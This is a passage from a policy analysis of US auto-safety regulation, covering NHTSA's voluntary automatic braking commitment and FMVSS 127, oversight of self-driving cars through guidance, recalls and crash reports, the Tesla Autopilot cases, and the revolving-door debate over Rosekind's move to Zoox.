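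Automatic braking kept improving after the agreement. Many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 repeatedly avoided hitting both the vehicle and the pedestrian dummy in NHTSA's tests, even at speeds above those the agency then used. IIHS gives a rating it introduced in 2019 part of the credit for pedestrian detection. Nonbinding ratings, which can easily be made stricter, seem to have raised performance more than the commitment's fixed minimum did.

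According to NHTSA, about 90% of new light vehicles built in 2022 had automatic emergency braking (AEB), but only about 65% of that model year's vehicles met the NCAP tests for avoiding a vehicle ahead. So roughly a quarter of new cars had a system that counted as AEB but fell short of the government's recommended performance. A binding standard at the NCAP level would have required those systems to perform better.

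### The rule NHTSA eventually wrote

In November 2021, Congress passed an infrastructure law that required NHTSA to issue a braking rule. The agency published its proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (2023), in June 2023 and the final rule in May 2024. The new standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127), is far stricter than the commitment.

| | Braking commitment (2016) | FMVSS 127 (2024) |
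|---|---|---|
| Vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | 95% of each company's output, with exemptions | All new vehicles |
| Vehicle ahead | Slow down by more than 10 mph from 12 or 24 mph, or by more than 5 mph from both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Avoid contact in daylight and darkness |
| Dynamic brake support | No requirement | Required |
| If a car falls short | No legal consequence | Recall |
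| Deadline | September 2022, or September 2025 for heavier vehicles | September 2029, or September 2030 for small manufacturers |

The 62 mph limit applies to tests in which the driver brakes, but not hard enough. If the driver doesn't brake, the car must avoid the vehicle ahead at up to 50 mph. Above the tested speeds, the system must still apply the brakes at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and about 45 mph for a pedestrian. The rule also includes tests for braking when nothing is in the way, and it bars carmakers from fitting a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off.

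In explaining the rule, NHTSA accepted much of what the petitioners had argued in 2016. It wrote that most deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, faster than the commitment's tests, and that voluntary measures are meant "to supplement rather than substitute for" safety standards. It also no longer trusted the market to spread the technology to all vehicles. Stability control and rear cameras had reached only about 70% of vehicles while NHTSA promoted them through NCAP, and it expected similar gaps for the best AEB systems. It was even less confident that the market would supply pedestrian detection, because this protects people other than the car's buyer. The agency was in substance describing the market failure it had not found in 2017.

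NHTSA was defending a rule that Congress had ordered, so it had an incentive to stress the commitment's limits. It also justified the rule by saying that the technology was "significantly more mature" than in 2016. That partly supports Rosekind, because a rule written in 2016 would probably have set lower speeds and might have left out pedestrians.

The agency estimated that FMVSS 127 would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million. It expected most cars to need only better software, and about 5% to need a second sensor. At that rate, an equally strict rule that applied from 2025 instead of 2029 would have saved about 1,450 more lives. The actual number is probably smaller, because an earlier rule would have been weaker.

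### The dispute over the deadline

Carmakers have fought the rule since it came out. They petitioned for changes in June 2024, and in November NHTSA made small corrections, refused the other requests and kept the deadline (Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024)). On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, whose members include General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, asked a federal appeals court to overturn it. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the group called the rule "practically impossible with available technology". Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* opposed the lawsuit, although the organization had agreed in 2016 to help monitor the voluntary commitment.

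The court has not ruled on the merits. In February 2025, the new Trump administration asked it to put the case on hold while the department reviewed the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). In March 2026, the department told the court that it was preparing to give carmakers two more years. The case was still on hold that April.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposal, published on 24 November 2026, to move the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. In the agency's preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for evidence on whether the requirements are practicable and whether cars might brake dangerously for no reason. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 deadline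 stands unless NHTSA finalizes the change.

Cathy Chase, who heads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, called the extension an "unnecessary delay" in the group's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). She found it remarkable that the industry could not comply by 2029 when 90% of new cars already had some form of AEB. But that 90% includes systems that only have to pass the 2016 test, so it is poor evidence that carmakers are close to meeting FMVSS 127.

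If cars built in 2025 still struggle with these tests, NHTSA could hardly have required them to pass in a rule begun in 2016. The petitioners had asked for less. They wanted a standard based on tests that NHTSA had already adopted or was developing, and their letter mentioned stopping from 45 mph, when Honda was already claiming 40. A standard at that level would have been much stronger than the commitment and much easier to meet than FMVSS 127. Under Rosekind, NHTSA could have started work on one while the carmakers carried out their promise.

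## Did voluntary guidance leave self-driving cars without effective oversight?

In comments to NHTSA on 22 November 2016, the Center for Auto Safety (2016) argued that the 2016 Policy left recalls as the only real federal check on how a car drives itself. Its acting director, Michael Brooks, signed the comments.

The Center objected that manufacturers have to certify only that their cars meet existing standards, which "do not begin to contemplate" advanced automation. The guidance covers automation but is not binding. States could have set their own rules, but NHTSA was urging them to leave regulation of the technology's performance to the agency alone. That left NHTSA's authority over defects, which the Center doubted the agency could use well. It called the defects office "critically understaffed" and inexperienced with software. NHTSA had needed NASA to look for software faults when Toyotas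 accelerated unexpectedly, and it had acted late on General Motors ignition switches and Takata air bags.

Rosekind shared some of this worry. The Center cited a Wall Street Journal interview in which he reportedly said that one of NHTSA's biggest fears was that carmakers would take advantage of the voluntary terms. David Strickland, an earlier NHTSA administrator who now spoke for a coalition including Google, Ford and Uber, had said that firms could decline to comply and "be within their rights".

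The request to the states is the weakest part of the argument. NHTSA could only ask, and without a federal standard on automated driving, states remained free to set their own rules. William Wallace of Consumers Union accepted this division at a December 2016 meeting, according to NHTSA's transcript, *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy Public Meeting* (2016). But he warned that states often lacked the expertise to judge these cars, and wanted NHTSA to tell them whether it had verified that a vehicle met the guidance.

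The Center also objected to new conditions on petitions for rulemaking, which were one of the few ways outsiders could press for a standard. NHTSA wanted petitioners to supply evidence such as a cost-benefit analysis, which most members of the public cannot produce because carmakers keep their parts prices confidential.

### What would happen to a company that ignored the guidance?

Suppose a company builds a car of conventional design that drives itself on highways. Its brakes, lights and air bags meet federal standards, so the company can certify it. In the safety assessment letter it sends to NHTSA, the company ticks "does not meet" for fallback, because the car cannot reliably stop somewhere safe when a sensor fails. NHTSA asks for details. Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told the December meeting that the company could answer "no thank you" and the agency could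 do nothing. Four months after sending the letter, the company starts selling the car. John M. Simpson of Consumer Watchdog joked that all a company needed was a 47-cent stamp to mail the letter (Simpson, in *NHTSA Needs Enforceable Motor Vehicle Safety Standards for Robot Cars*).

Kurdock went too far, because NHTSA could compel answers with a special order. Erika Jones, a former NHTSA chief counsel, said at the same meeting that the agency had recently sent one to the maker of the Comma One, a device that added automated driving to existing cars. The maker then withdrew the device from the market. A large carmaker might answer the questions and keep selling its product.

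To force a recall, NHTSA would have to prove that the car itself had a defect that posed an unreasonable risk. A ticked "does not meet" box would not be enough, because Congress had barred the agency from enforcing guidelines and the tick might mean only that the company had not documented its process.

The company would still have to worry about lawsuits and insurance. Tom Karol, who represented insurers at the meeting, said that if the crash numbers looked wrong, premiums would rise so high that people probably couldn't keep the car. That is a deterrent, but insurers set premiums from past crashes, so it takes effect only after crashes have happened.

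### Could recalls have been enough?

In an enforcement bulletin published three days after the Policy, NHTSA (2016) argued that its defect authority, which does not depend on a standard, was flexible enough to keep up with automation. The agency treats software, including updates, as motor vehicle equipment. If it knows the cause of a hazard, it can find a defect before anything has failed on the road. It can also find a defect when the danger comes from misuse that the manufacturer should have foreseen. In principle, NHTSA could therefore have recalled the car in the example before its first crash.

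Rosekind had also shown that he would use these powers. In 2015 NHTSA imposed penalties of $105 million on Fiat Chrysler over its handling of recalls and $200 million on Takata, although both totals included sums the companies would owe only if they broke their agreements with the agency. In May 2016 Takata agreed to recall another 35 to 40 million air bag inflators, more than doubling what was already the largest automotive recall in American history, according to Fortune's *This Secretive Self-Driving Car Startup Has Hired Obama’s Top Safety Regulator* (2017).

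This record shows that Rosekind was not timid about enforcement, but it is less useful for judging whether NHTSA could find a software fault before it hurt somebody. Sean Kane, a safety researcher who had worked with the Center for Auto Safety, told the December meeting that the Takata problem had been going on for a decade. He blamed such crises partly on weak or missing standards, which he said left the agency without enough technical understanding to enforce the law well.

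### The new powers NHTSA put up for discussion

Rosekind acknowledged at the meeting that the agency's current powers "may not be sufficient". The Policy listed 12 possible new tools and resources, and the two most contentious were premarket approval and imminent hazard authority. The Center complained that NHTSA had set no timetable for any of them.

Under premarket approval, nobody could sell a self-driving car until the government had tested or reviewed it. Strickland opposed this because, he said, no test could show that a car would handle everything it might meet on the road, and European carmakers concentrated on getting one car through approval, after which regulators left it alone. He also feared that approval would delay technology that could save lives. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, shared some of these concerns but thought there were many options between full approval and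 none. A company could, for example, notify the regulator and give it a chance to object. Smith preferred to require each developer to explain how it would define, measure and monitor safety, and have the regulator judge whether the explanation was reasonable.

No consumer group sat on that panel. Kurdock, who was on an earlier panel, wanted the safety assessment to be mandatory and more specific. He suggested that NHTSA require some basic tests and let companies choose the rest, as long as they gave the agency the results. This moderate proposal would have closed much of the gap in oversight without requiring NHTSA to approve every car.

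Imminent hazard authority would let NHTSA order immediate action against a serious danger. Rodney Slater, a former Transportation Secretary, supported it because the department's other transport agencies already had it. Kane supported it too, but thought that standards should come first. Jones saw no need for it. She said that NHTSA could already order a recall and ask a court to enforce it, and that the agency that regulates other consumer products had not used its own imminent hazard power in at least 25 years. But she suggested that NHTSA might need the power to issue a temporary rule keeping a poorly understood technology off the market. Such a rule would have dealt with the critics' hypothetical company more directly than imminent hazard authority, which is mostly useful once a product is on sale. Congress granted neither of the two powers on the agenda.

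### The free-market objection

Free-market groups thought the guidance might bind companies too much. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A Free Market Response to the Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* welcomed most of the Policy but objected to the model permit system for states. The group argued that NHTSA could not call its recommendations voluntary and then encourage states to mandate them, and that it should go through rulemaking if it wanted a mandate. The R Street Institute's *Self-driving car makers shouldn’t have to ask NHTSA ‘mother, may I?’* complained that the guidance had not gone through the usual notice and comment, yet California was already treating it as binding.

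The two groups and TechFreedom also asked who would decide whether a company had complied. Scribner, Adams and Szoka (2016) pointed out in *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, R Street Institute, & TechFreedom* that companies would have to send long legal interpretations instead of simple answers because the guidance was so loosely worded. The objection is fair, because a company can challenge a rule in court but has much less recourse against a vague recommendation that a state official has turned into a permit condition. The consumer groups and their free-market opponents therefore agreed that binding requirements should come from rulemaking, but they disagreed about whether to have any yet. Scribner and colleagues thought it was too early for objective standards.

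Miller, Beales and Pérez (2016) objected even to the notice period, arguing in *Public Interest Comment on The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's Policy Guidance* that the four-month letter would probably delay new systems by at least four months. They estimated that if automation cut deaths from new vehicles by just 1%, delaying it by one model year would lead to 26 more deaths in 2018 and more than 300 over the lifetime of that year's cars. They thought reviewing systems in advance would save few lives, because new features start on few cars. Even the most popular model of 2015 would have had only about six driver deaths in its first year.

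But 26 is 1% of the deaths they expected from all new vehicles, while six is the total for the drivers of a single model. If new features start out on few cars, delaying them also leads to few deaths. The estimate also assumes that the new systems are safer, which is what a review would check.

### The Tesla crash as a test of defect authority

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a truck trailer that was crossing a highway in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Neither he nor the car braked. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to watch the road.

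In July, Claybrook, Ditlow and their allies criticized Rosekind for not seeking a recall. They said a system that couldn't tell a white truck from a bright sky should never have gone on sale. At the least, they wanted NHTSA to ask Tesla to make drivers keep their hands on the wheel, or to rename Autopilot "pilot assist", until the investigation ended.

NHTSA closed the investigation on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. It concluded that automatic braking systems of the time were not designed for vehicles crossing the car's path, and that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. It also reported that Tesla's crash rate had fallen by almost 40% after the company introduced automatic steering. A statistics firm later obtained the data through a lawsuit and found that the mileage records for most of the cars were incomplete, which made the 40% figure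 unreliable. The Center had warned that NHTSA was poorly equipped to investigate this kind of technology, and the mistake supports that warning.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which cannot order recalls, reached a different conclusion in September 2017. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for relying too heavily on Autopilot. But it also found that Tesla's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds.

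NHTSA could legally have sought a recall over the same concern, Autopilot's weak supervision of drivers. Four months before it closed the case, it had stated in a bulletin that foreseeable misuse could amount to a defect. But the agency chose to treat the driver's inattention mainly as his own failure.

NHTSA later changed its approach. In August 2021, it opened an investigation into Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles while on Autopilot. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to add warnings and controls meant to keep drivers attentive. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part. It also opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

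The recall came more than seven and a half years after the Florida crash. That was hardly faster than the eight to ten years that recent standards had taken, according to NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, who cited that timeline at the December 2016 meeting to defend voluntary tools.

A standard limited to highly automated vehicles would not have covered Autopilot. Kurdock and his free-market opponent Marc Scribner both said at the December meeting that NHTSA should pay more attention to the less automated systems already on the road.

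### From guidance to compulsory crash reports

The guidance became weaker before any binding requirement arrived. In September 2017 the Trump administration replaced the 2016 Policy with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, which no longer covered privacy, data sharing or ethics, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Submits Comments on New Automated Driving System Federal Guidance*. The R Street Institute welcomed the repeated statements in the new guidance that it was voluntary and that states should not turn it into permit conditions. Companies could now publish a "voluntary safety self-assessment" whenever they liked, instead of sending NHTSA a letter four months before testing.

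Few companies published the voluntary safety assessments. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, before Uber had published one. When the NTSB reported on the crash in November 2019, only 16 companies had published an assessment, although dozens were testing. The board asked NHTSA to make the assessments compulsory and to review them, but they stayed voluntary.

NHTSA did consider rules. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) acknowledged that the agency's earlier notices had focused more on vehicle design than on how well the automated system performed, and asked the public how the agency should oversee that performance. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, later urged Congress to build on this framework by making companies follow the industry's own safety standards, one of which he had helped write. *Written Testimony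 of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) described a "near vacuum" of requirements for the computer driver, apart from recalls that often came after serious harm. Koopman expected frequent software updates to overwhelm regulators who relied on recalls.

The first major binding requirement came in June 2021, when NHTSA ordered more than 100 companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving or Level 2 systems within a day of learning about them. NHTSA used powers it already had in 2016, so Rosekind could have issued a similar order. This is probably the clearest missed opportunity of his tenure, because a regulator needs crash reports even if he thinks it is too early to set standards.

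Unlike the safety assessment, the order has had legal force. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its initial reports, and in 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. California had suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, before Cruise recalled its cars. In 2016, consumer groups had wanted to preserve this kind of state action.

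NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report serious crashes, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a car needed towing. Covington (2026), a law firm, calls the changes modest and notes that NHTSA still acts on the reports. In May 2026, for example, after reviewing crash reports and video, the agency began investigating how Avride's self-driving cars change lanes and respond to obstacles.

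Standards for how the cars drive have made much less progress. In the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, another voluntary program. The Trump administration withdrew it on 26 June 2026, noting that few companies would have joined and that safety groups thought a voluntary program would not be comprehensive enough. By then NHTSA had proposed several rule changes for cars without manual controls, such as dropping the requirement for a brake pedal. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the agency called whether they brake at the right moment "an independent question".

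At the end of June 2026, there was still no federal standard on that point, ten years after Rosekind said regulations would come "without question". The SELF DRIVE Act, which would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles, was still a bill. A United Nations forum had just approved, with American support, a global regulation on automated driving, but it has no force in the United States unless NHTSA adopts it through rulemaking. In March, the NTSB had recommended regulations for Level 2 systems after two more fatal crashes in which drivers relied too much on the systems.

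### Rosekind's move to Zoox

In May 2016, Consumer Watchdog asked Rosekind and Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx to promise not to work for developers of self-driving cars for seven years after leaving office. They refused. In July, Consumer Watchdog, the Center for Auto Safety, Claybrook and another consumer organization asked President Obama to request the same pledge, but he did not.

On 3 April 2017, less than three months after Rosekind left NHTSA, the self-driving company Zoox announced that it had hired him as chief safety innovation officer. Consumer Watchdog said in *Former NHTSA Chief Rosekind’s Move to Robot Car Company Zoox* that the move "completely undermined" the credibility of the 2016 Policy. Simpson accused him of "shopping his resume" to the industry while the agency was drafting the Policy, but the group offered no evidence that he had discussed a job then.

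The move does show that the critics' worry about a revolving door was reasonable. An official who hopes to work for an industry has a reason not to antagonize it, even if nobody has offered him a job. Zoox also stood to gain from a flexible federal approach, because the vehicle it was developing had no manual controls and needed exemptions from existing standards.

But the job does not show that the Policy was wrong, or that Rosekind wrote it to please an employer. NHTSA had avoided ambitious rules for decades before he arrived, and the administration that followed asked even less of companies. He had also imposed heavy penalties on carmakers, which a regulator hoping to work in the industry would be unlikely to do. The job has no bearing on whether his arguments about slow rules and outdated standards are sound.

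Hemmersbaugh's move to General Motors looks worse. Fortune reported that his résumé described him as the Policy's principal author. In December 2016 he chaired the public discussion of whether safety assessments should stay voluntary, and in January 2017 the company hired him as a policy director.
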